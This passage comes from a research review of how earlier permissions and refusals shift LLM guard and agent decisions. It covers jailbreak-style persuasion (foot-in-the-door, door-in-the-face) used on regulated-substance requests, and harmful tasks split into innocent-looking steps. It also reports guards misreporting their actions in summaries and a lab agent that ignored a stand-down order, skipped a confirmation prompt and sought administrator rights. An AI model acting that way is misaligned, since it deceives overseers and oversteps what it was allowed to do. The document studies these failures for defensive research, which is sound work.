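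| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 192 | 74.5% | 52.1% | 0.0008 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 192 | 99.5% | 85.9% | 0.0002 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 192 | 77.6% | 67.2% | 0.0011 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 192 | 92.2% | 82.8% | 0.001 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 192 | 94.8% | 85.9% | 0.028 |
| Jais-3-7B | 1,536 | 99.6% | 90.9% | 0.0004 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 1,536 | 99.9% | 94.7% | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,536 | 100.0% | 96.2% | 0.058 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,536 | 100.0% | 98.9% | 0.0009 |
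| Seed-OSS-36B | 1,536 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.1225 |

The safe rate fell in every model, by between 0.3 and 47 points. A model's record without a lookalike is a poor predictor of how far its safe rate will fall. Qwen3.5-4B and Seed-OSS-36B look almost equally safe in the third column, but adding a single lookalike raised Qwen3.5-4B's violations from 2 in 192 runs to 58.

For Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B, the drop is not statistically significant. Neither model violated after an ordinary item, so the p-value is $2/2^m$, where $m$ is the number of groups of related runs that contain a violation. Seed-OSS-36B made only four violations, so its p-value could not be much below $2/2^4 = 0.125$. (It is 0.1225 because the researchers estimated the p-values by random sampling.) Gemma made 58 violations, but its p-value implies that they came from only about five of the 48 groups, so a few scenarios seem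 to cause most of them. In repeat tests both models had p-values below 0.05, though Seed-OSS-36B's drop was only about 0.2 points.

The table probably overstates the typical drop. Tian and colleagues tried up to three sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, and reported each model at the setting with the largest effect in a planned test. At the one setting shared by all models, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B never violated in either version, and Jais-3-7B's drop was not distinguishable from zero. The setting can also matter a lot for a single model. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation to 45 in 192 runs at the shared setting, but from 18 to 34 at the least restrictive one.

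The result is reliable for the strongly affected models. Seven of them had 17 repeated runs of the two versions, and the 95% interval for the effect was above zero each time. The effect also remained when the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain it. Longer queues did not weaken it. In Qwen3.6-35B at the shared setting, the drop grew from 9 points with ten items to 25 with twenty and 37 with thirty.

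The effect did not carry over to every kind of task. Tian and colleagues ran seven affected models on three new tasks, using two separate sets of scenarios. Four models showed a clear effect in each set when the guard approved timesheets. When it dispatched maintenance work orders, two models showed a clear effect in one set and three in the other. No model showed one in either set when the guard sent out contracts. Contracts with changed clauses needed the legal department's approval first, which looks like the same structure as the other tasks, and the researchers don't explain why the results for this one were different.

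### Similarity, number and distance

Making the two items more similar made a violation more likely. In a further experiment with refunds, Tian and colleagues kept the forbidden refund at $2,400 and varied the amount of the approved one. The table shows how often each model then paid the forbidden refund. Each figure comes from 96 runs.

| Amount of the earlier approved refund | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Nemotron-3.5 | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
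|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookalike | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| $210 | 14% | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| $800 | 21% | 14% | 17% | 0% |
| $2,150 | 56% | 29% | 58% | 6% |
| $3,000 | 55% | 38% | 67% | 38% |
| $8,000 | 70% | 57% | 40% | 6% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that violations rise as the approved amount approaches the forbidden one, $2,400. This holds for approved refunds up to $2,150, but both Qwen models violated most after the $8,000 refund, the furthest from $2,400. These two models may be treating the earlier approval as an upper limit, which would make $2,400 acceptable. The two Nemotron models violated less after $8,000 than after $3,000, which fits Tian and colleagues' conclusion better.

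An approved exception to a different rule had less influence. In some models, it raised violations less than half as much as the lookalike did, and in others it lowered them.

The number of lookalikes made little difference. In Qwen3.5-4B, the violation rate rose from 0% to 15% when one lookalike came immediately before the forbidden item, and to 8% after four. In Nemotron-3.5, it rose from 6% to 54% after one and 63% after four. The effect was no weaker when the lookalike came eight items earlier, with violation rates of 22% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron-3.5.

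Lookalikes after the first add little, perhaps because the first already gives the guard a case that closely matches the current one. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, a few examples had little effect on serious harms, and the rate of harmful responses kept rising over hundreds of examples. Dai and Patel also found that harmful examples had the most effect just before the final question.

### Editing the guard's history

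The swap experiment mentioned earlier tests whether the guard is influenced by its own decision to release the lookalike or only by reading that someone lifted a restriction. Tian and colleagues rewrote the release as another action $a'$, either a skip or a question to the user, and measured how much more often the guard then took the same action at item 7:

$$\delta_{a'} = \Pr(a_7 = a' \mid \text{release rewritten as } a') - \Pr(a_7 = a' \mid \text{original history})$$

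where $a_7$ is the guard's action at item 7. The lookalike and the note lifting its restriction stay in the history. If only the note mattered, $\delta_{a'}$ would be zero.

Violations changed with the rewritten action in all seven models of the main test, under both replacements. The guard was more likely to skip the forbidden item when the history showed it skipping the lookalike, and more likely to ask again when the history showed it asking about the lookalike. Replacing the action with a skip also removed about all of the lookalike's increase in the probability of the forbidden tool call, measured on a logarithmic scale (97% in Qwen3.5-4B and 101% in Qwen3.5-9B).

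That doesn't quite prove that reading the note has no influence. Skipping a file that the guard was allowed to delete sets a cautious precedent, which may push the guard towards skipping the next one. The swap therefore removes a push towards release and may also add a push away from it.

Self-imitation could explain the result even if the two items were unrelated, since Wan and colleagues found that agents copy their own earlier turns whatever those turns contain. Tian and colleagues tested this by making the same swap at item 3 in the queue where that item was ordinary, and the skip rate at item 7 changed only about a fifth as much. General copying therefore accounts for a small part of the effect, and most of the effect depends on the resemblance between the items.

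Tian and colleagues also took runs that had ended in a violation, deleted the lookalike's entire turn, and measured how much of the probability of the violation disappeared, subtracting the drop from deleting an ordinary turn. The share was 96% in Qwen3.5-9B, 92% in Qwen3.5-4B, 47% in Qwen3.6-35B, 29% in Nemotron-Cascade-2 and 23% in GLM-4.7-Flash. The last two models released many forbidden items even without a lookalike, so most of their violations did not depend on one. The low share for Qwen3.6-35B is harder to explain, because that model almost never violated without a lookalike. The subtraction may account for some of the shortfall, because the net share cannot reach 100% if deleting any turn lowers the probability.

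Finally, Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status beside it wherever it appeared. This removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Where they compared it with restating the rule, it removed more of the effect. So the guards can follow a restriction when told that it applies, but they make mistakes earlier, in deciding whether the rule covers the item. Writing out the status isn't a practical fix, because a system that already had each item's status could block the action directly.

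### Whether the guard judges the item allowed

A guard that releases a forbidden item may have misjudged the item as allowed, or may have recognized that it was forbidden and released it anyway. To see which, Tian and colleagues had guards write a one-word verdict before each tool call. In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-Cascade-2 and GLM-4.7-Flash, most of the extra violations followed a verdict of ALLOWED.

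Guards made the same mistake in their end-of-run summaries. After approving a $2,150 refund that had a manager's approval and a $2,400 refund that did not, Qwen3.5-9B reported that a manager had approved both, so anyone relying on its summary would conclude that it had followed the rules. In the matching run with an ordinary item 3, it noticed that the $2,400 refund lacked approval and asked the user what to do.

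There are exceptions. In one run, Nemotron-3.5 gave the forbidden refund the verdict VIOLATION, paid it anyway, and then claimed in its summary that a manager had approved it. In another, Qwen3.6-35B approved a timesheet and noted on its next turn that the approval might have been wrong because the record had no exception from the personnel department.

The verdicts are weaker evidence of what the guard believes than they seem. A guard that handles the earlier items correctly has already written ALLOWED several times, including once for the lookalike, so it could be copying the word along with the action. Asking for a verdict may also change what the guard does. The summaries don't have the copying problem, but the guard writes them afterwards and may be justifying what it did.

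Tian and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two Qwen models. It told the forbidden item apart from an ordinary one perfectly, with or without the lookalike, so the models still represent the restriction tag internally when they release the item. But the probe also classified the lookalike as restricted. It therefore detects the tag, not whether the restriction still applies, and can't show that the guard represented the hold as active.

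Agents sometimes act against a correct judgment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found cases in three open models where a model judged that a tool call should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. Pushing the model's internal state in the direction that makes it answer BLOCK reliably changed the judgment, but it changed the preferred action less than 11% as much as a push in a direction derived from the action itself. Those models needed a stronger link between judgment and action. A stronger link would not help with most of the violations Tian and colleagues examined, because the judgment itself appears to be wrong.

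### Requests sent more than once

Even a small chance of releasing a forbidden item adds up if the cloud model keeps asking. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the guard releases forbidden item $u$ in a single request. The guard withholds that item in all of $N$ independent requests with probability $(1-p_u)^N$. Averaged over $M$ items, the chance of at least one release is therefore

$$P_N = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u=1}^{M}(1-p_u)^N$$

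If the guard releases each item with the same probability $p$, the probability of at least one release in $N$ requests is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 5%, the guard withholds every item in 13 requests with probability $0.95^{13} = 0.513$, and in 14 requests with probability $0.95^{14} = 0.488$. So after 14 requests, at least one release is more likely than not.

Using the average release rate for every item overstates the risk when items differ in their chance of release. If half of the items have a 10% chance per request and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but the probability of at least one release in 14 requests for the same item is only 39%, because the guard never releases half of the items however often the cloud model asks.

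Using new scenarios, Tian and colleagues measured the risk directly by sending the same request ten times, each time in a new session so that the guard had no record of having refused. The chance that Qwen3.5-4B released the item at least once was 7% without the lookalike in the queue and 45% with it. For Nemotron-3.5 it rose from 18% to 75%, for granite-4.2-8B from 22% to 28% and for Gemma-4-E4B from 0% to 7%. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B released about 30% of forbidden items after a lookalike. If every item were equally likely to be released, the chance of at least one release over ten requests would be 97%. The measured 45% suggests that the model releases some items almost every time and others almost never.

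A new session clears the record of earlier permissions only if the agent has no lasting memory. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that notes can carry a permission from one session to the next.

### A customer-service benchmark and thinking mode

Tian and colleagues checked the effect outside their own queues using τ²-bench, a customer-service test described in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In its telecom section, an agent helps simulated customers with their phone lines and must follow a written policy. Tian and colleagues say they added a rule against lifting a line's suspension after its contract has ended, but the published policy already contains that rule, so they may only have restated it. Either way, the guards did not have to infer it.

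All four models lifted a suspension against the rules more often after correctly lifting another suspension than after turning on roaming for another line. The models ran with thinking on, their default mode, in which they write out reasoning before they act. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 237 of 384 runs after the correct lift and in 18 of 384 after the roaming change. The counts were 76 and 10 of 384 for Nemotron-Cascade-2, 20 and 1 of 384 for Qwen3.5-4B, and 19 and 2 of 768 for Qwen3.5-9B.

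This control is weaker than the one in the queues, where the guard used the same tool on the ordinary item and on the lookalike. Here, only the precedent version includes an earlier lift, so some of the increase may come from repeating a recent tool call. All the runs also involve the same 24 customers.

The effect was smaller in Nemotron-3.5 with thinking on. Adding the lookalike to the queue raised the model's chance of at least one release in ten requests from 15% to 42% with thinking on and from 18% to 75% with thinking off. The two tests also differed in sampling settings and number of scenarios, so thinking may not account for the whole difference.

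As a further check, Tian and colleagues adapted the protocol from *Minions* (2025), in which a cloud model and a model on the user's device work on a task together by exchanging messages. They told the local model which values it could disclose and removed the original system's privacy filter. After correctly sharing two values of the same kind as a restricted one, Qwen3.5-4B disclosed the restricted value in 79% of runs, compared with 53% after it had answered two questions about room numbers. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.7-Flash showed smaller increases. The researchers list only models in which disclosure rose, so these results don't show how common the effect is. The high disclosure rates in the control runs also show that the models guarded restricted values badly even without a precedent.

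### Past decisions taken from a database

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models with past decisions that the models had not made. Each model decided refund and claim requests under a written policy after seeing three similar past cases. All the requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some tries and denied on others. On policies adapted from those of real companies and public bodies, changing only the recorded decisions in the past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points in DeepSeek and 33 in GPT-5.6 Luna. The same change raised it by 31 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 on invented policies.

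As with the lookalikes, the effect depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. DeepSeek's increase was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request itself, but only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

Other results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek approved the new request 44% of the time when the record correctly showed approvable past cases as approved, compared with 55% when there were no past cases. The first condition is the closest match to a correctly released lookalike. The lookup step may account for part of the gap, but Yao and colleagues also found that showing approvable cases without any decision lowered approval, perhaps because the new request looked weaker next to them.

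They also had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases itself before a close one in the same conversation. Approval of the close case was 9 points lower after three approvals than after three denials, with an interval from 27 points lower to 5 points higher. This is not a clear effect, and it shows no sign of the one Tian and colleagues report. But the earlier cases were not near-copies of the new request, and the right answer to a close call is in doubt, whereas a file on legal hold is plainly off limits. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

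### Small models and generated tasks

All 13 models in the main study are small enough to run on one graphics card, with between 2.5 and about 36 billion parameters. The seven largest ran in a compressed form that stores their weights less precisely. Size within that range does not predict the effect. Nemotron-3.5, with about 30 billion parameters, was affected far more than MiniCPM5-2B, with 2.5 billion, and Seed-OSS-36B was hardly affected. Further training nearly eliminated violations in eleven of the models, so small size doesn't make the effect unavoidable. The study gives no estimate for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

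A program generated the queues and scripted the cloud model's side, which let the researchers change one item at a time but left out most of what happens in real work. Every main queue contains an item whose restriction still applies, and half contain a lookalike a few places earlier. The overall risk depends as much on how often the two occur together in ordinary use, which is unknown, as on the drop in the safe rate. A company with many files under legal hold, some of them recently released, would see such pairs regularly, while one that rarely grants exceptions might almost never see them.

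## Small requests followed by larger ones

In Tian and colleagues' queues, a lookalike permission led to violations although nobody was trying to cause them. A user can deliberately create a similar sequence by first asking for something the model will grant, then for something related that it would normally refuse. Social psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique and have studied it in people since the 1960s.

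The technique could work on a model for either of two reasons. Complying once may make the model more willing to comply again, which is a precedent effect. Or the user may have divided a harmful task into pieces so small that no single request looks harmful, in which case the model would have agreed to each one even without the earlier requests.

### The persuasion study

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven persuasion techniques on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked the models to explain how to make one of six regulated substances. For each combination of model, substance and technique, they ran 500 conversations with the technique and 500 without it, or 126,000 in total.

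Meincke and colleagues call the foot-in-the-door technique commitment. The user first asks about a related substance, and after the model answers in full, asks about the regulated one. In the control conversations, the user asks about the regulated substance straight away. Commitment raised compliance from 47% to 83%, the largest rise among the seven techniques. Average compliance across all the techniques rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques by these figures, because each one's effect varied a lot with the wording of the prompts.

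Jordan (2026) breaks the commitment result down by model in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan gives only the rise for Haiku, but the two rates can be estimated from the pooled figures because each model had the same number of conversations.

| Model | Asked directly | After the smaller request | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.7% | 65.8% | 33.1 |
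| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.2% | 86.1% | 59.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 82% | about 98% | 15.9 |

Haiku's small rise doesn't show that it resisted the technique, because it already answered most of the direct questions and its rate could rise by at most 18 points or so. The smaller request multiplied the odds of answering by about four for GPT-5 mini, about 17 for Gemini and at least six for Haiku.

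All these rates count any reply that was not a refusal as compliance. That includes replies graded at the middle level of the scale, which named the ingredients but left out details such as quantities and temperatures, so the 83% is not the share of conversations that produced usable instructions.

According to Jordan, the grader was GPT-5 mini, so it also graded its own replies. Meincke and colleagues compared its grades with those of two human raters and found a correlation of about 0.73. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that this comparison covered 70 conversations, so the true correlation is probably between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. A grader can also correlate well with humans and still be consistently too lenient or too strict. That would make the individual percentages unreliable, but it could hardly produce a 36-point gap between two conditions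 that it graded in the same way.

The choice of substances matters more for how far the result generalises. Meincke and colleagues tested a long list of candidates and kept the substances that the models sometimes refused to discuss and sometimes discussed. Any influence can have the largest effect on requests like these, and the study doesn't show what a smaller first request does when a model refuses firmly. Which requests get mixed responses also varies by model. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini refused five of the six target questions in at least three of four tries, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol refused only one that often.

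### What the first request has to be

The commitment conversations contain an exchange that the control conversations lack. The 36 points therefore combine the effects of having complied, having any earlier exchange, and having a page of relevant chemistry in the context.

Jordan's experiments suggest what effect an earlier exchange has by itself. Nine models were asked for a negative verdict on a real institution, such as which advertising agency was most complacent about its known problems. In one condition, the user first asked a harmless factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer. This lowered compliance with the verdict request in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. In GPT-5 mini, the same fixed version that Meincke and colleagues had tested, compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%.

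If an earlier harmless exchange also makes models more cautious about drug questions, the effect of the related request is larger than 36 points. But when Jordan repeated the test with requests that the models had sometimes refused on public benchmarks, the harmless question had no effect or raised compliance slightly. The drop therefore depends on the kind of request and cannot simply be added to the result for commitment.

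Together, the two studies suggest that a first request makes compliance with a second more likely only if the two requests are similar. That fits Tian and colleagues' finding that close resemblance mattered in the guards they tested, and Dai and Patel's finding that harmless examples did not make their four models noticeably more compliant.

By contrast, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Breaking ReAct Agents* that tool-using agents carried out a harmful request in 76.4% of cases on average if they had first carried out a harmless, unrelated request planted by an attacker, compared with 41.9% if they had not. Newer models have long since succeeded the four they tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, so the finding is best read as historical.

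Jordan describes the first compliant answer in the persuasion study as scripted. If so, the study's figures don't directly measure what happens after a model has freely answered the smaller question.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model notices a persuasion tactic. A series of related, increasingly sensitive questions is hard to recognize as a tactic because many honest conversations look like that. This may be one reason commitment did so well, but it would not explain why flattery raised the same three models' compliance by only seven points while appeals to a shared identity raised it by 22.

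### After part of a borderline task

Sometimes the smaller request is part of the larger one, or the model has already partly answered a borderline request. In another of Jordan's conditions, the user first asked for an extreme version of the verdict request, a complete ranking of every institution of its kind, and then for the single verdict. Claude Opus 5 gave the single verdict 42.3% of the time after cleanly refusing the ranking, and 97% to 98% of the time after any other first reply.

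Two other explanations fit this result at least as well as a strong pull towards consistency. First, the first reply often already contained the verdict, so Opus 5 only had to repeat itself in those conversations. Of 15 first replies that Jordan read, four gave the full ranking and seven were full refusals. Second, the topics on which Opus 5 gave a partial ranking were presumably those on which it saw less reason to refuse, so it would have been more likely to give the verdict whatever it had said before. This is another form of the problem of willing agents. To measure the pull itself, an experimenter would have to insert the same partial answer into every conversation and compare the results with those from an inserted refusal.

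The pressure to finish a half-done job can also make an agent look as if it is trying to be consistent with its earlier compliance. That pressure would be the same if someone else had done the first half.

### Harm spread over innocent-looking steps

Suppose a user asks the office agent to copy all customer addresses into a spreadsheet, then to move the spreadsheet into the folder for press material, and then to make that folder public. Many employees have good reasons to make any one of these requests, but together the three publish the customer list. If the agent carries out the third request, it may do so because it never considered the three together, and its earlier compliance may have had no influence on its willingness.

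*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,653 tasks of this kind, in which each step looks legitimate but the whole adds up to harm, such as leaking data or destroying files. Most are debugging or maintenance jobs with a missing piece, and the agent can complete the job only by supplying something harmful. The researchers ran agents in three harnesses, mostly with open models, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the complete records. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent did the harm, for the six models that ran in two of the harnesses.

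| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% |

Feng and colleagues write that the rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but three of these six models had higher rates in Claude Code. The harness clearly affects the rate, nearly tripling it for Kimi K2, but not in the same direction for every model.

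These agents often complete harmful jobs when the harm comes in pieces, but the reason isn't clear from the high rates alone. An agent may have failed to recognise the harm, recognised it but continued because the job was nearly finished, or been willing to do the same thing if asked directly. A rate of 83% would be little evidence that splitting up the job increases compliance if the same agent also complied 80% of the time when a user stated the harmful goal openly.

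*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that models go along with split-up harmful tasks partly because they don't recognize the harm. The researchers wanted to train small open models to notice harm spread over several turns, and they needed examples of safe actions. They took a harmful task that an attacker had split over several turns, gave it to the same model with the objective spelled out, and checked the action it chose. The safe actions became the training targets for the split version. The method depends on the models often acting safely once the objective is plain, even though they had gone along with the same task in pieces.

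The trained component condenses the whole trajectory before each action and feeds the result back into the model. With it, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with about 20% to 34% under the best competing defence. This fits the idea that the models hadn't seen the whole task, but doesn't prove it, because a component trained to stop harmful runs would also stop those in which the agent had seen the harm and carried on. The spelled-out version of the task also puts everything into one request, so it removes both the disguise and the agent's earlier compliance.

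### An experiment that separates the two causes

To tell the causes apart, an experimenter has to vary them independently. For example, in a task whose last step completes some harm, the agent could carry out the earlier steps itself in half of the runs. In the other half, the files would be identical, but the record would show that someone else did those steps. In some runs within each half, the experimenter would also add a plain sentence before the last step saying what the steps add up to. The following rates at which the agent takes the last step are invented.

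| Who did the earlier steps | Overall goal left unstated | Overall goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 70% | 30% |
| Someone else | 62% | 10% |

Write $r$ for these rates, with $A$ for the agent and $O$ for someone else, and with $U$ for unstated and $S$ for stated. Then

$$\text{hidden harm} = r_{O,U} - r_{O,S} = 0.62 - 0.10 = 0.52$$

$$\text{precedent, goal visible} = r_{A,S} - r_{O,S} = 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$$

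The first difference involves no earlier compliance by the agent, so only the disguise can explain it. Neither the disguise nor the unfinished work can explain the second difference, because in both groups the agent knows the goal and the work is equally unfinished. In these invented data, most of the harm comes from the disguise, but the agent's earlier compliance adds a good deal.

Earlier compliance may affect an agent's judgement by making the next step look permitted. If so, stating the goal would remove the precedent effect too. Tian and colleagues saw roughly this when they wrote each item's status next to it. The gap between the rows would be large while the goal is unstated and almost disappear once it is stated. The left column therefore matters as well, because an experimenter who looked only at the right column would conclude that precedent played no part.

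Two details could spoil the comparison. If the added sentence sounds like a warning, it will lower the rates by itself, so it should describe the goal in the words a user would choose when asking directly. If the other party in the record is the user, the agent may take the finished work as a sign that the user has the authority for the rest, so another agent with the same role would be a better choice.

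Hidden harm can't explain the rise in compliance from 47% to 83% in the persuasion study, because the final question openly names the regulated substance in both conditions. The earlier answer may have directly made the models more willing to comply, or it may have made the user look like a chemist with a legitimate interest.

### The agent that installed 107 components

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which an agent at a university laboratory took increasingly drastic steps. The laboratory ran six agents. One used Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations, and could execute any command on the system. Another used Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the first agent's work.

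The head of the laboratory had asked both agents about a software tool for developers. The operations agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the head decided to wait. The reviewing agent told the operations agent to stand down, and the operations agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent in effect thanked him for his approval and started the installation in the same turn. The agent took five steps in about nine minutes.

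| Step | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary installation within the project | Stopped at a confirmation prompt |
| 2 | The same, skipping the prompt | Installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's existing skills |
| 3 | Installation for the whole system | Succeeded |
| 4 | Setting up access to an outside service | Failed |
| 5 | Installation with administrator rights | Blocked by the system's permissions |

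The head then noticed and told the agent to stop. About 18 hours after the incident began, the reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package during a routine check. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a full review found days later.

The sequence resembles a foot-in-the-door, with each step reaching further than the one before, but the log doesn't show that earlier compliance led to the later steps. Earlier compliance can't explain the first unauthorised step, because the agent had previously accepted an order to stand down. For the later steps, the simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to get the tool working and did whatever came next. Cuadros and Maiga say that the failure of each step triggered the following one, but by their own list steps 2 and 3 succeeded, and the agent still went further after each of them. That fits both an agent working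 through an installation and one that had grown bolder.

The agent had also decided at the start that it had approval. If it thought this approval covered the whole installation, it had no reason to reconsider at step 5, whether or not it had taken steps 1 to 4. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in Anthropic's audit when it treated an old request as permission to delete 120 jobs.

Cuadros and Maiga offer another reading. The agent had instructions to ask first when uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. They suggest that the forwarded thread led the agent to give the second instruction more weight than the order to stand down. They point out that the agent had run for about two weeks with the same access without a comparable incident, but they don't claim that the thread alone caused this one. They treat the agent's later explanation of its behaviour as a self-report, not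 as evidence of what happened inside the model.

A single incident has no matched history for comparison, but the log could be used to test whether the agent's own earlier steps led it to seek administrator rights. An experimenter could restore the record to just before step 5, have the same model choose its next action many times, and then repeat this with steps 1 to 4 attributed to a technician. If the agent sought administrator rights equally often in both versions, having taken the earlier steps itself would not be the reason. If it did so less often when the steps were attributed to the technician, the precedent effect would account for the difference.

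## How earlier refusals carry forward

An earlier refusal might strengthen a later one. Tian and colleagues saw this in edited histories, where a guard that seemed to have skipped the lookalike was more likely to skip the forbidden item too. In ordinary conversation, though, a user who is refused often comes back with a smaller request. Social psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique when the requester plans it from the start, asking for too much and expecting a refusal before asking for the smaller thing they wanted.

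In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to a smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request. Later reviews confirmed the effect but found it small. If a refusal simply made the next refusal more likely, making the larger request first would reduce agreement to the smaller one.

### The door-in-the-face experiment

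Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. As in the test with the harmless question, each of the 60 items asked for one negative verdict on a real institution. The larger version asked for the complete ranking and told the model to call the ranking objectively correct and anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

For each item, every conversation ended with the same small request, word for word. In one condition, nothing came before it. In another, the user first made a larger version of the same request, and in a third, the larger request was on a different topic. The model's reply to the larger request stayed in the context. There were ten conversations for each model, item and condition, or 16,200 in total. Two judge models from other companies graded each final reply, and Jordan counted it as compliance only if both judges did.

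The last column of the table comes from a separate batch of the same size, in which the user first asked a harmless factual question about the institutions. The rates for direct requests in the two batches differ by at most 2.1 points.

| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version | After a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 10.8% |
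| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% |

The technique raised compliance in four Anthropic models, with the largest increase, 38 points, in Opus 5. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 18 to 25 points less often than when asked directly. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Neither capability nor the starting rate explains these differences. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its compliance rose less, and Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from nearly the same rate but moved in opposite directions.

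Opus 5 cleanly refused only 57.5% of the larger requests, but in the conversations where it did refuse, the gain is still 27 or 34 points, depending on how Jordan weights the items. Jordan chose the items because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, but this selection doesn't create the gain, because Jordan measured the model's direct rate again in the experiment. However, all 60 items are variations on one kind of question that few agents receive.

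### What the refusal itself contributes

After an unrelated refusal, compliance fell by 12 to 31 points on five models, rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and barely changed or fell slightly on the other two. The five large drops look like refusals carrying forward. But compliance also fell on all nine models after the harmless question, so any earlier exchange may cause a drop, whether or not it included a refusal. That result also counts against the idea that any earlier cooperation makes models less likely to refuse.

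The fairer comparison is between the unrelated refusal and the harmless question. Five models complied more often after the refusal than after the harmless question, and only GPT-5.6 Sol complied noticeably less often, by about six points. This comparison is still imperfect because the harmless question shared its subject with the final request, while the refusal did not. Jordan points out that the experiment did not include a harmless question on a different subject, which would settle this.

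Jordan's smaller experiment with benchmark requests provides better evidence for carry-over. It covered six models and 399 model-request pairs, with one conversation per condition. The harmless question made little difference to compliance, but the unrelated refusal, which came from the same category of request, lowered it.

| Model | Requests | Compliance after a refusal minus compliance after a harmless question |
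|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | −17 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 144 | −6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | −16 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 105 | −21 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | −25 points |

The sixth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had only nine usable requests. The individual figures are rough, but all are negative, which is close to a precedent effect in the safe direction. This may not be desirable, because the benchmarks label these requests harmless or controversial, not harmful.

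### Whether models keep to the scope of a refusal

Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. If it declines to rank advertising agencies because it would be guessing at an objective order, that reason doesn't apply to a request for one opinion, so the model can grant it without contradicting itself. If it declines to write a phishing email, the same reason applies to a shorter one, so the refusal carries over.

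Some of the results fit this explanation. Two model-based coders classified the 60 refusals of the direct requests and agreed that 53 were based on a lack of knowledge. There was no refusal that both judged to call the request wrong in itself. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the request than after refusing something unrelated, and the difference was significant for seven. The technique did not significantly increase compliance on any model for the benchmark requests, which mostly asked for usable content such as instructions or code.

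Other results fit this explanation poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its opinion 26.2% of the time when asked directly and 1.0% after refusing the ranking, although giving an opinion is as far outside the scope of that refusal as it is for Opus 5. Jordan accounts for this by adding a general reaction to having refused, which differs between model families, but the explanation can then fit almost any pattern.

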